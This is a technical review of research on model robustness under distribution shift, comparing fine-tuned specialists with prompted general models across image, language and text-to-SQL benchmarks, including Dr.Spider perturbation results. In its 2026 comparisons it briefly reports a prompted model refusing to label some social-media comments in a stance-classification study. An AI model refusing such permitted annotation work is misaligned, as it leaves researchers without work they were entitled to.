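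They tested this by training some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, and evaluating all of them on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when that test set came from YFCC. The accuracies on ImageNetV2 were the same in both comparisons, so the apparent advantage came from the choice of in-distribution test set.

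Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two ID scores at once. They first make a test set from each training source, labeling the captioned images automatically by matching captions to class names. They then train models on each source, on parts of it and on mixtures of the two, and measure every model's accuracy x on the first ID test set, y on the second, and z on the shifted one. With logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), least squares then finds the weights w₁, w₂ and constant b that best fit

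logit(z) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b

With two predictors, the fit is a plane instead of a line. The plane's predicted OOD accuracy, converted back from the logit scale, replaces the line's prediction in the calculation of effective robustness.

Suppose w₁ and w₂ are both 0.5 and b is −0.28. Model A scores 80% on the first ID test set and 60% on the second, model B scores 60% and 80%, and both score 65% after the shift. B looks more robust if only the first test set is used, because its ID score is lower but its score after the shift is the same, and A looks more robust if only the second is used. The plane predicts 65% for both, since 0.5 × 1.39 + 0.5 × 0.41 − 0.28 is about 0.62, the logit of 65%, so neither model has any effective robustness.

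The plane fitted Shi and colleagues' models much better than a line did where the two differed most. When they compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, R² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 with the line to 0.982 with the plane. The LAION models' average effective robustness over four shifts fell from about 6 points to zero. Part of this change follows from the method, because the LAION models were among those used to fit the plane. But Shi and colleagues also tested downloaded CLIP models that were not used in the fit. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

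The new calculation doesn't change any model's accuracy on the shifted images, only the explanation. Broad training data made CLIP better at many kinds of image, and its accuracy after the shift is about what one would predict from its accuracy on both in-distribution test sets.

In the invented example with Models S and P, the general Model P's 7.6-point surplus has the same weakness, because the benchmark resembles only Model S's training data. Shi and colleagues' correction would also need a test set that resembles Model P's pretraining data. They list private training data as a limitation of their method, so it can't be used on most commercial general models.

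CLIP's advantage also depends on the kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that the advantage came mainly from natural shifts and that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on other shifts. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), CLIP's accuracy was only 38.25% on LangAdv, a set of difficult images produced through changes in language. Some tests may also be too easy for CLIP. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that CLIP's pretraining data may have included some of the benchmark data. These newer tests still rely heavily on CLIP, so they are weak evidence about the general models a hospital could use in 2026.

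### Which shifts pretraining helps with

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, looked for a rule to explain why pretraining helps on some shifts and not others. They fitted a baseline to 78 models trained only on ImageNet and compared it with 55 models pretrained before being fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the 55 scored well above the baseline on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNetV2, none was more than 1.8 points above it, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion images with text.

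Their explanation starts from logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Suppose the training inputs vary in only some directions. Gradient descent then ends at

final weights = weights fixed by the training data + the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the data

Pretraining supplies the starting weights, so it can affect only inputs that vary in directions missing from the training data. Kumar and colleagues use the same fact about perpendicular inputs to explain distortion, but here the surviving pretrained weights help.

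Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift *out-of-support* if it introduces inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training distribution, and *in-support* if it only changes how often familiar inputs occur. They made two shifts of each kind by editing ImageNet. In one in-support shift, a color tint indicated the class in the training images but not in the test images. In one out-of-support shift, they turned the test images upside down. Pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness on the in-support shifts and substantial effective robustness on the out-of-support shifts.

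Natural shifts usually mix images that look like ImageNet's with images that don't, so the researchers trained a classifier to separate the two. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped much more with the unfamiliar-looking images. On ImageNetV2 it helped with neither group, perhaps because the new photographs are harder to classify but still look familiar.

For text-to-SQL, this would mean that pretraining helps a specialist with column names and subjects that Spider lacks. It would help little if Spider taught the specialist to match words literally and the hospital's staff simply ask fewer literal questions. Fixing that requires better training examples, but perhaps not many. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to recognize blond hair in a collection of portraits where 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning on the whole collection gave very little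 effective robustness, while fine-tuning on 64 images, half of them real portraits and half copies edited to have the other hair color, gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness. The model also worked on men, although all 64 images showed women.

On the satellite image dataset FMoW, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a gain from pretraining, but Miller and colleagues' fine-tuned models had stayed on the line relating benchmark accuracy to accuracy after the shift. The results may differ because the first group started from CLIP and the second from ImageNet models.

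### When higher benchmark accuracy goes with lower accuracy elsewhere

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, whereas the surveys described above found either a positive linear relation or no clear one. An inverse relation can arise when models rely on a shortcut that points to the right answer in one dataset and the wrong answer in the other, for example if two animals appear against each other's usual backgrounds in the second dataset.

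Researchers used Camelyon17 and ten copies of one network, each pretrained with a different random seed. For each copy, they retrained only the last layer, using ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every copy, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fell as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy, over which OOD accuracy first rose and then clearly fell.

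Earlier surveys could easily have missed this inverse pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten copies together, the falling lines merged into a vertical band that looked like random variation. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods.

These results show that inverse relations exist in real data, but not how common they are. The results don't overturn the rising trend across hundreds of very different ImageNet models, and they matter more for choosing among close variants. For example, a developer who saves a text-to-SQL specialist at many points in training and releases the version with the best Spider score may release one that is past its peak on other databases. Teney and colleagues argue that studies which select models by ID accuracy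 will miss the best OOD models whenever the relation is inverse.

Recognizing that an input is unfamiliar is a different task from classifying it correctly, but it shows a related pattern. Across the 56 models in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), this ability improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 76%. Above that, it declined slightly as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08).

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

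Plotting OOD accuracy requires labeled images from the new source, just as the hospital needs reference queries to measure accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that the same kind of line often appears for *agreement*, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels.

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Run several models on ID and OOD inputs, and compute each pair's agreement on both.
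2. Plot OOD agreement against ID agreement on the probit scale and fit a line.
3. Check the fit. If the agreement points are scattered, the accuracy points probably are too, and ID accuracy is a poor guide.
4. Otherwise, use the slope and intercept of the agreement line to convert each model's known ID accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

On ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, close to those of the accuracy line. For a model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts about 77% on ImageNetV2, two points more than the accuracy line does. Baek and colleagues report average errors of at most two points on datasets where the pattern holds. On Camelyon17, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so the poor fit for agreement correctly indicated a poor fit for accuracy. The two lines matched only for neural networks,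 and nobody has fully explained why.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained base are a harder case because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the fine-tuned copies differ. Copies trained on the same data in a different order, or on different parts of it, agreed almost as often on OOD data as on ID data, which makes the shift look milder than it is. Starting each copy with a different random output layer worked better. For CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it cut the average relative error of the predictions from about 37% to 15%. It also worked best for language models that answer questions by marking a passage of text.

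The hospital could try this by collecting real questions, running several parsers on them and counting how often two parsers' queries return the same result. A high count might be misleading, because parsers that all match words literally will often agree on the same wrong column. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement-based estimates are systematically too high when models rely on such misleading cues. *ALSA* (2025) proposes a different estimator that uses the scores a classifier gives to each possible class. Its error stayed below 10% on every dataset in the comparison, but a model that writes SQL has no fixed list of classes to score. Baek and colleagues' models were also all trained on the ID data, so their line may not apply to a prompted general model. The hospital will probably have to write some reference queries to learn how accurate that model is on the hospital's own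 tables.

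## Language tasks: fine-tuned small models against prompted large ones

Language models are more like the hospital's two candidates than image classifiers are, because a general language model can attempt a new task from written instructions. Two studies from 2022 and 2023 compared fine-tuned and prompted models on many language datasets. The general models they tested are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what a general model can do in 2026. The studies are still useful for seeing on which tasks and under which shifts specialists lose their lead.

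### The BOSS benchmark

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks and 20 datasets. For each task, a specialist trains on one dataset. Its in-distribution (ID) score comes from held-out items in that dataset, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) scores come from three other datasets for the same task.

| Task | ID set | OOD sets |
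|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis: is a text positive, neutral or negative? | Amazon product reviews | DynaSent (sentences chosen or written to fool classifiers), SemEval (tweets), SST (film reviews) |
| Toxicity detection: is a comment abusive? | Civil Comments | AdvCivil (comments with added typos and distracting sentences), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (machine-written) |
| Language inference: does one text follow from another? | MNLI | ANLI (written to fool models), ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (written by people and a model together) |
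| Entity recognition: which words name people, places and so on? | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (Reuters news), E-NER (legal texts), WNUT (social media) |
| Question answering: which words in a passage answer the question? | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | AdvQA (written to fool models), NewsQA (CNN articles), SearchQA (quiz questions with search results) |

Yuan and colleagues collected candidate datasets for each task and picked a large, varied one for training. They then looked for OOD sets from other sources, preferring text that a similarity model rated as unlike the training text. Finally, they fine-tuned T5-large, a smaller relative of the T5-3B model in Picard, and favored the remaining candidates on which it did worst. (For entity recognition they used DeBERTa.) In toxicity detection, for example, they dropped a set of posts from a white supremacist forum because the fine-tuned model still scored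 80% on it. They made an exception to the similarity rule for adversarial sets. AdvQA's passages have a similarity of 96 out of 100 to SQuAD's, but people wrote its questions to expose the weaknesses of models trained on SQuAD.

This procedure favors prompted models in any later comparison, because it removes sets on which a specialist does well and applies no such filter to the general model. For question answering, Yuan and colleagues kept three of seven candidate OOD sets. The fine-tuned model averaged 64.7 on all seven but 50.8 on the three they kept, where OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo beat it with a zero-shot average of 54.2. The fine-tuned model averaged 75.2 on the other four, for which the preprint gives no prompted scores.

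Chance adds to the bias, because some of the specialist's low scores will be partly bad luck, and on at least three of the five tasks the final comparison reuses the scores that guided the selection. A new training run would probably score slightly better on the same sets.

These choices suit the aim of BOSS, which was to find hard tests, but they mean that the 15 OOD sets are not a fair sample of the shifts a specialist might meet. If the hospital's questions differ only moderately from Spider's, the specialist would probably lose less accuracy than the BOSS results suggest.

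### How OOD scores changed as ID scores rose

Yuan and colleagues also looked at fine-tuned models alone. They varied model size, the number of training examples, the number of weights they trained and the length of training, then plotted OOD scores against ID scores, much as Miller and colleagues did for images.

The familiar pattern, in which performance under shift rises linearly with in-distribution (ID) performance, appeared in entity recognition, in sentiment analysis and on two of the three toxicity shifts. Sentiment analysis had two rising lines, a shallow one that came mostly from the smallest T5 model and a steep one that began at about 85% ID accuracy, where the larger models were.

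In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly with SQuAD scores up to a turning point, after which a small gain on SQuAD brought a large gain on the other datasets. The change was sharpest on SearchQA. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work on the training data and only later learn the task itself. If text-to-SQL specialists behave the same way, the last few points gained on Spider might raise accuracy on the hospital data more than the earlier points did.

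On language inference, OOD accuracy first fell and then recovered as ID accuracy rose. The proposed explanation is that the data contain an easier "distractor task", such as checking how many words the two texts share. Models of middling ability would get better at the distractor, which hurts their OOD accuracy, while more capable models would learn to ignore it. D'Amour and colleagues' hundred BERT models differed most from one another on tests of the same word-overlap cue.

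AdvCivil was the only test set where OOD accuracy simply fell as ID accuracy rose. Its edits keep a comment's meaning but disturb the surface cues in the text, so a model that relied on those cues would lose the most accuracy. Teney and colleagues found a similar inverse relation in tissue images, but AdvCivil was designed to break the cues.

These explanations are plausible, but they come from earlier papers, and Yuan and colleagues did not test them by measuring which cues their models used. They also removed outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer, so the data may follow these shapes less closely than the plots suggest. A shape only becomes visible after testing many models on the new data, so a hospital with one specialist model and one Spider score can't tell which side of a bend its model is on.

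### Fine-tuned models against gpt-3.5-turbo

Yuan and colleagues compared the fine-tuned specialist directly with five larger, prompted models. The table below compares it with gpt-3.5-turbo used zero-shot, with the specialist's score first in each cell. Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two.

F1 gives partial credit. If P is the share of the model's answer that is correct and R is the share of the correct answer that the model gave, then

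F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In question answering, precision (P) and recall (R) measure word overlap between the model's answer and the right answer. If the right answer is "three newspapers" and the model answers "three", P is 100%, R is 50% and F1 is 67%.

| Task | ID set | OOD set 1 | OOD set 2 | OOD set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon 90.9 / 85.6 | DynaSent 47.4 / 74.5 | SemEval 49.9 / 68.3 | SST 75.2 / 77.0 |
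| Toxicity | Civil Comments 88.6 / 76.1 | AdvCivil 50.7 / 80.6 | Implicit Hate 62.3 / 52.7 | ToxiGen 65.7 / 72.8 |
| Inference | MNLI 89.4 / 68.8 | ANLI 36.2 / 46.8 | ContractNLI 37.1 / 50.8 | WANLI 63.3 / 49.0 |
| Entities | Few-NERD 79.9 / 36.5 | CoNLL 69.1 / 51.4 | E-NER 48.0 / 30.3 | WNUT 45.5 / 33.4 |
| Questions | SQuAD 93.1 / 81.2 | AdvQA 51.2 / 50.5 | NewsQA 63.8 / 47.7 | SearchQA 37.5 / 64.4 |

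The specialist leads on every ID set, by about 19 points on average. On the OOD sets gpt-3.5-turbo leads by about three points on average, and it is ahead on eight sets to the specialist's seven. (These scores are from the first preprint. Another of its tables gives the specialist somewhat higher OOD scores for toxicity, which would cut the average gap to about two points without changing who leads on any set. In the abstract of their NeurIPS conference version, Yuan and colleagues draw the same overall conclusions.)

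Prompting's three-point lead on the OOD sets is small, given how Yuan and colleagues chose them, and it shrinks to about one point without AdvCivil. That is closer to a tie than to a win for prompting, but the fine-tuned models' loss of a 19-point lead is harder to dismiss.

Some of gpt-3.5-turbo's wins are on datasets where the specialist did very poorly. ANLI has three possible answers, so the specialist's 36% is barely better than guessing. On ContractNLI, two weaker models, T0-3B and T5-3B, both scored exactly 46.29% zero-shot, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question. The specialist scored below 46.29%, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored only a little above it.

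In entity recognition, by contrast, the specialist led by 12 to 18 points on all three OOD sets. The task has exact conventions for where a name begins and ends and for what counts as an organization, for example. Yuan and colleagues aligned the labels of the OOD sets with Few-NERD's, so much of what the specialist had learned about those conventions probably still applied. A prompted model had only a short instruction to work from and had to answer in a strict format, and T0-3B and T5-3B scored zero on all four entity sets. Text-to-SQL also demands exact output, but general models' pretraining data includes plenty of SQL.

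The specialist also did well on WANLI, a dataset based on MNLI, where it kept about 14 points of a 21-point lead. The fine-tuned CLIP model similarly kept most of its lead on the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

LLaMA-7B, used zero-shot, beat the specialist on only three of the 15 OOD sets. Solved examples from the ID set helped gpt-3.5-turbo most in entity recognition, where its OOD average rose from 38 to 44, still about ten points behind the specialist. Examples from the OOD dataset's own training data were usually no better than examples from the ID set, except in question answering, where they raised gpt-3.5-turbo's NewsQA score from 50.4 to 56.6. Yuan and colleagues think this is because question-answering datasets differ in length and style, and the examples show these differences. A few solved queries over the hospital's own tables might help a general model for the same reason.

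Yuan and colleagues caution that the general models' pretraining data may have included some of the OOD sets, which would make the models' scores on those sets too high.

### Question answering at equal ID scores

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tests over 350 models on one task, whereas BOSS compares a handful of models on many. The models range from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. The paper uses SQuAD as the ID set and measures OOD performance on 15 other datasets, which cover sources such as Amazon reviews, school textbooks and medical articles. It measures effective robustness relative to the trend among fully fine-tuned models.

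Zero-shot and in-context models were well above that trend, so a prompted model would likely do better on the other datasets than a fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score. However, the best fine-tuned model scored much higher on SQuAD than any prompted model. It led the best in-context model by more than 10 points there, but the two did about equally well on the OOD sets. CLIP's linear classifier showed the same pattern, with training giving it a large lead on the benchmark and almost none elsewhere.

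Shi and colleagues' objection to the CLIP results also applies here, because each prompted model saw at most four examples from SQuAD. The objection does not affect the tie between the two best models, since that comparison doesn't depend on any baseline.

Awadalla and colleagues also found that robustness depended on the fine-tuning method. The usual method adds a new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Models that instead learned to write out the answer with their existing output layer kept more of their robustness, at least when they trained on few examples. This fits Kumar and colleagues' theory. Text-to-SQL specialists that keep a general model's output layer probably belong with the more robust group. But GPT models in that group became less robust as their training examples increased from 16 to 1,024, and a Spider specialist trains on thousands.

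Most other choices, including architecture, model size and whether all the weights or only a small fraction were trained, made no visible difference. Six copies of one model with different random seeds had nearly the same average robustness. This looks more reassuring than D'Amour and colleagues' results, but an average over 15 datasets can hide differences on any one of them.

Methods meant to make fine-tuning more robust helped little in either study. Awadalla and colleagues tried two, including FreeLB, which trains a model on slightly altered inputs, and found no noticeable gain. Yuan and colleagues found FreeLB the best of the five they tried. It improved results on more than half of the BOSS datasets, but mostly by small amounts. Combining several models lowered scores almost everywhere.

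The two studies' results differ on SearchQA. gpt-3.5-turbo had its biggest question-answering win there, but in Awadalla and colleagues' survey, prompted models lost their usual advantage on it, except for GPT-J and OPT-175B, two of the larger ones. One reason may be that quiz questions depend on general knowledge, and larger models have more of it. Another is that Awadalla and colleagues cut each passage to 200 tokens for in-context learning, while SearchQA passages average about 640 words, so the answer may often have been missing. The cut can't be the whole explanation, because they describe it only for in-context learning and the zero-shot models also lost their advantage.

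### Comparisons with general models of 2026

By 2026 the ID gap had nearly closed on one classification task and was still wide on others.

The gap between fine-tuned and prompted models nearly closed in emotion classification. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models label social-media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using 10 datasets in five languages. The specialists were two encoders, small models that turn a text into a label. The zero-shot systems included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and several "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the four emotions' F1 scores.

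The three best zero-shot systems, including GPT-6 Luna, averaged about one point below an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset as the test, but 8 to 15 points above encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset. A hospital choosing among these options should fine-tune only if it can label its own data, because an encoder fine-tuned on another hospital's data would score lower than either alternative.

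This design avoids two weaknesses of BOSS. Each dataset serves as a test for encoders trained on the others, so no one had to pick out shifts where specialists fail. An encoder trained on the target dataset is also tested on it, which shows how hard the test is. When the BOSS specialist drops from 93 on SQuAD to 37 on SearchQA, it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to the shift and how much to harder questions.

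Although the measured gap is one point, Piccolo and colleagues can't rule out a true gap of four or five, and on individual datasets either approach won by up to 22 points. They also kept only texts labeled with one of four familiar emotions, which may suit a zero-shot model better than a finer set of labels would. The advantage under shift over one of the two encoders may not extend to new datasets.

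Fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, the largest dataset. This fits the finding of 2024 studies, repeated in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), that fine-tuned encoders tend to beat prompted models when there are enough labeled examples. But fine-tuning can also win with very few. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used only 900 Reddit comments about three false claims, and models had to decide whether each comment endorsed the claim, corrected it or did neither. RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 after fine-tuning, while the best zero-shot model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50.

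Most of the difference came from comments that endorsed a claim, often indirectly through sarcasm or emotion. RoBERTa had trained on comments about the same three claims, so this is only an in-distribution result. The wording of the labels also affected scores. On one topic, replacing general labels with ones written for that claim raised a zero-shot score from 0.31 to 0.54, a bigger change than the gap between Haiku and RoBERTa. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.42 with general labels, partly because it refused to label some comments. Lee and colleagues attribute the refusals to its safety training.

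The gap was smaller but still clear in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which tested models on sorting 2,000 political events into categories. The weakest of three fine-tuned models was right 72.9% of the time, while the best prompted model, Gemini Flash, was right 65.9%. The prompts contained no solved examples, which would probably have narrowed the gap, according to the paper. Neither Flash nor Haiku is its maker's strongest model, so both studies probably understate what a general model could do in 2026.

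Prompting may have caught up where the labels are common words and still fall behind where they depend on an annotator's private rules, though three studies are too few to establish this. Anger means roughly the same thing to everyone, but an annotator has to decide where endorsing a claim ends and joking about it begins. If the pattern is right, much of a specialist's ID lead comes from learning conventions that a longer prompt could state, such as whether "patients" means registered people or occupied beds.

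Recent evidence on performance after a distribution shift is scarcer. Besides the emotion study, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that grade other models' answers and found zero-shot use preferable to fine-tuning on data from another domain. Fine-tuning made the models somewhat better at judging readability and conciseness but worse at judging factuality.

None of these 2026 comparisons covers entity recognition, where gpt-3.5-turbo scored 43 points lower on the ID set and also trailed on every OOD set. They don't show whether newer general models have caught up on tasks with strict output conventions, such as text-to-SQL.

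## Text-to-SQL tests that edit the question, the schema or the query

Several research groups have built perturbation tests for text-to-SQL by editing items from Spider's development set, which has 1,034 questions over 20 databases. The edits change how a question refers to the database, how the database represents its data, or what the question asks for. The results can show which changes reduce a specialist's accuracy more than a prompted model's.

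### Three sets of reworded questions

*Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Spider-Syn to stop models from relying on matches between words in a question and table or column names. Four graduate students replaced the questions' words for tables, columns and occasionally stored values with synonyms, such as "nation" for "country", and left the databases and queries unchanged. The synonyms had to suit the subject, so "flight code" could replace "flight number", but "country" couldn't replace "nationality" in a database where "country" means country of birth. The students checked one another's choices, and native English speakers then reviewed them again.

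Four specialists trained on Spider lost between 21 and 29 points of exact set match on the new questions. The most accurate, the parser RAT-SQL with BERT as its text encoder, fell from 69.7% to 48.2%. Its queries still mostly had the right keywords (F1 fell only from 0.90 to 0.88), but F1 for the columns after `SELECT` fell from 0.91 to 0.70. Many of the new errors were therefore wrong columns, as you would expect from a parser that relied on matching words.

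Part of the loss is easy to recover. When Gan and colleagues trained the same parser on reworded questions, it scored 59.9% on Spider-Syn and lost only two points on Spider. They also raised the score to 62.6% without retraining. They listed synonyms for each column, and if one of them appeared in the question, they used it as the column's name in the parser's input. However, the list contained the same synonyms as the test questions. With automatically chosen synonyms, the score was 56.0%. The hospital could try this method by listing the words its nurses use for each column.

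A synonym for a column name still gives the parser a word to match. In *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020) created Spider-Realistic by removing the column names from 508 questions, much as one might shorten "cities whose country is France" to "cities in France". The wording names every column that the query compares with a value in 39.2% of Spider's development questions, compared with 1.8% of Spider-Realistic's. Deng and colleagues found that this share ranged from zero to 11.4% in eight older text-to-SQL collections, so Spider's questions name columns unusually often.

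Gan, Chen and Purver (2021), in *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*, examined a different weakness. Their set, Spider-DK (for "domain knowledge"), has 535 items, of which they edited 265 and left 270 as they were. The edited questions need small pieces of knowledge that the wording doesn't supply:

| Knowledge | Wording | What the correct query does |
|---|---|---|
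| A word that stands for two columns | "the name of the teacher" | Selects `firstname` and `lastname` |
| Simple inference | dates of birth "from old to young" | Sorts in ascending order |
| Another form of a stored value | "in the US" | Looks for "USA" |
| A word that implies a condition | "abandoned dogs" | Requires `abandoned_y = 1` |
| A column name that resembles an SQL function | "max speed higher than 1000" | Uses the column `max_speed` without computing a maximum |

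A parser can take a shortcut by repeating whatever usually goes with a phrase in the training data. In Spider's training questions, "from old to young" appears more often with ages, which sort in descending order, so a parser that has learned to write descending order for this phrase sorts dates of birth the wrong way. Most of the knowledge needed for the edited questions is similar to what the training questions already require. RAT-SQL with another encoder, GAP, got 98.4% of 125 training examples requiring such knowledge right but only 27.1% of the edited questions, so high accuracy on the training examples evidently did not show that it had learned the general rule.

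The edits also changed the ranking of the specialists. The BERT version of RAT-SQL scored higher than the GAP version on the original versions of the 535 items (73.3% against 67.8%) but lower on Spider-DK (40.9% against 44.1%). IRNet, a weaker parser, scored 53.8% on the originals but nearly matched the BERT version on the 265 edited questions (19.2% against 19.6%). Gan and colleagues explain that IRNet looks up the names of countries, states and cities in ConceptNet, a general knowledge base, which helped with questions like the one about the US.

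### The 17 edits in Dr.Spider

Dr.Spider also includes edits to the database and edits that change a question's meaning. Chang and colleagues made three kinds of edit to the database, nine to the question and five to the query, producing about 15,000 pairs of original and edited items.

A program edited the databases by picking columns at random and replacing their names from lists of synonyms and abbreviations. It updated the reference query to match and left the question unchanged. In the hardest kind of edit, experts proposed columns that hold the same information in another form, such as year of birth instead of age. Chang and colleagues kept only questions whose query uses a changed column, because earlier work had found that changes to other columns do little harm. The scores are for affected questions only, so a hospital with just a few oddly named columns would see a smaller overall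 drop in accuracy.

To edit the questions, Chang and colleagues first asked crowdworkers to write five paraphrases of each of 100 Spider questions. The crowdworkers saw a short description of the database instead of its schema. Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The researchers sorted these into nine kinds, then used five examples of each kind to prompt OPT, a general language model with 66 billion parameters, for 20 paraphrases per question. A second model removed paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning, and rules removed those of the wrong kind. Three annotators who knew SQL made the final selection, accepting 63% of the paraphrases they saw.

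Some faulty items probably remain. Most paraphrases had only one reviewer. On the 5% that all three annotators reviewed, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changes of meaning are also easy to miss. The paper's examples of good paraphrases include one by a crowdworker that turns a request for all airlines with at least ten flights into a request for the number of such airlines, which needs a different query.

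A query edit changes one detail of what the question asks, so the correct query changes too. For comparisons and sort order, the new wording uses phrases common in Spider's training questions, so that the change in meaning is not mixed with a change in style.

The table gives execution accuracy before and after each edit for two models, Picard and Codex. Codex is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on code from GitHub. Chang and colleagues prompted it without fine-tuning it on Spider.

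| Edit | Example | Picard, % | Codex, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Database** | | | |
| Synonym for a column name | `country` → `nation` | 73.0 → 56.5 | 68.9 → 62.0 |
| Abbreviated column name | `ranking_points` → `rank_pts` | 74.9 → 64.7 | 70.2 → 68.6 |
| Same content in another form | `age` → `birthyear` | 88.7 → 43.7 | 78.8 → 51.6 |
| **Question** | | | |
| Synonym for an SQL keyword | "the highest number of flights" → "the most flights" | 72.6 → 66.3 | 63.8 → 55.5 |
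| Keyword implied by the phrasing | "the number of singers" → "how many singers" | 85.0 → 82.7 | 88.5 → 85.2 |
| Synonym for a column | "type of pet" → "category of pets" | 71.0 → 57.2 | 68.4 → 54.7 |
| Column implied by the phrasing | "the name of teachers" → "which teachers" | 86.9 → 64.9 | 80.8 → 51.1 |
| Column implied by an attribute | "the greatest number of year" → "the longest" | 58.8 → 56.3 | 68.9 → 46.2 |
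| Column implied by a value | "own cats as pets" → "own cats" | 82.9 → 69.4 | 86.2 → 71.4 |
| Synonym for a value | "USA" → "US" | 72.5 → 53.0 | 72.1 → 59.9 |
| Several of these at once | "the top 3 largest population" → "which three countries" | 74.4 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 53.7 |
| Other rewording | "What is the average" → "Show me your data on the average" | 79.6 → 78.3 | 76.6 → 69.7 |
| **Query** | | | |
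| Comparison | "more than one" → "at least one" | 68.0 → 68.0 | 73.6 → 66.9 |
| Sort order | "oldest to youngest" → "youngest to oldest" | 79.2 → 74.5 | 57.8 → 57.8 |
| Number not stored in the database | "3 youngest winners" → "5 youngest winners" | 83.2 → 77.1 | 87.8 → 89.3 |
| Stored text | "from France" → "from Netherlands" | 64.7 → 65.1 | 73.3 → 72.4 |
| Stored number | "more than 150" → "more than 145" | 86.3 → 85.1 | 80.5 → 79.3 |

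### Picard against prompted Codex

Picard scores 79.3% on Spider's development set and Codex scores 74.0%. The averages below weight each kind of edit equally. R is relative robustness accuracy, the share of correct answers that stay correct after the edit.

| Edits | Picard, % | Codex, % | Picard's R, % | Codex's R, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 78.9 → 55.0 | 72.6 → 60.7 | 69.0 | 80.0 |
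| Question | 76.0 → 65.0 | 75.3 → 60.8 | 82.0 | 77.3 |
| Query | 76.3 → 74.0 | 74.6 → 73.1 | 93.3 | 91.6 |
| All 17 | 76.6 → 65.9 | 74.6 → 64.4 | 83.0 | 81.9 |

Averaged over all 17 kinds of edit, Picard's lead over Codex hardly changes, from 2.0 points before the edits to 1.5 after. But database and question edits have large, opposite effects. Codex overtakes Picard on all three kinds of database edit, while Picard's lead on question edits grows from 0.7 points to 4.2. After the edits, Picard is ahead on nine of the 17 kinds and Codex on eight.

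Weighting each test set equally also affects the results, because the sets range from 119 to 2,853 items. If every item counts equally instead, Picard's overall lead after the edits is 0.9 points, and Codex moves ahead on query edits by 73.1% to 71.7%. With margins this small, a comparison of the models' robustness is useful only if it specifies whether the question, the schema or the query was edited.

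The edit that abbreviates column names is probably the most relevant to a hospital with columns like `adm_dt`. Picard loses ten points on it and Codex less than two, so Picard goes from 4.7 points ahead of Codex to 3.9 behind. Chang and colleagues suggest that Codex had seen many databases with abbreviated names in GitHub code. If so, its pretraining data covered the shift, which is one way a model can rise above the usual trend under Miller and colleagues' theory.

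Chang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Codex's weakness on questions that only imply a column. Codex learned to write code from docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to functions, and these may rarely resemble spoken questions. The researchers call their analysis subjective because OpenAI had not fully published Codex's details.

Codex's advantage over Picard on database edits could also come partly from its size. Codex is far larger, and Chang and colleagues found that larger T5 models kept more of their correct answers. R on database edits rose from 38.2% for the smallest T5 model to 59.6% for T5-3B.

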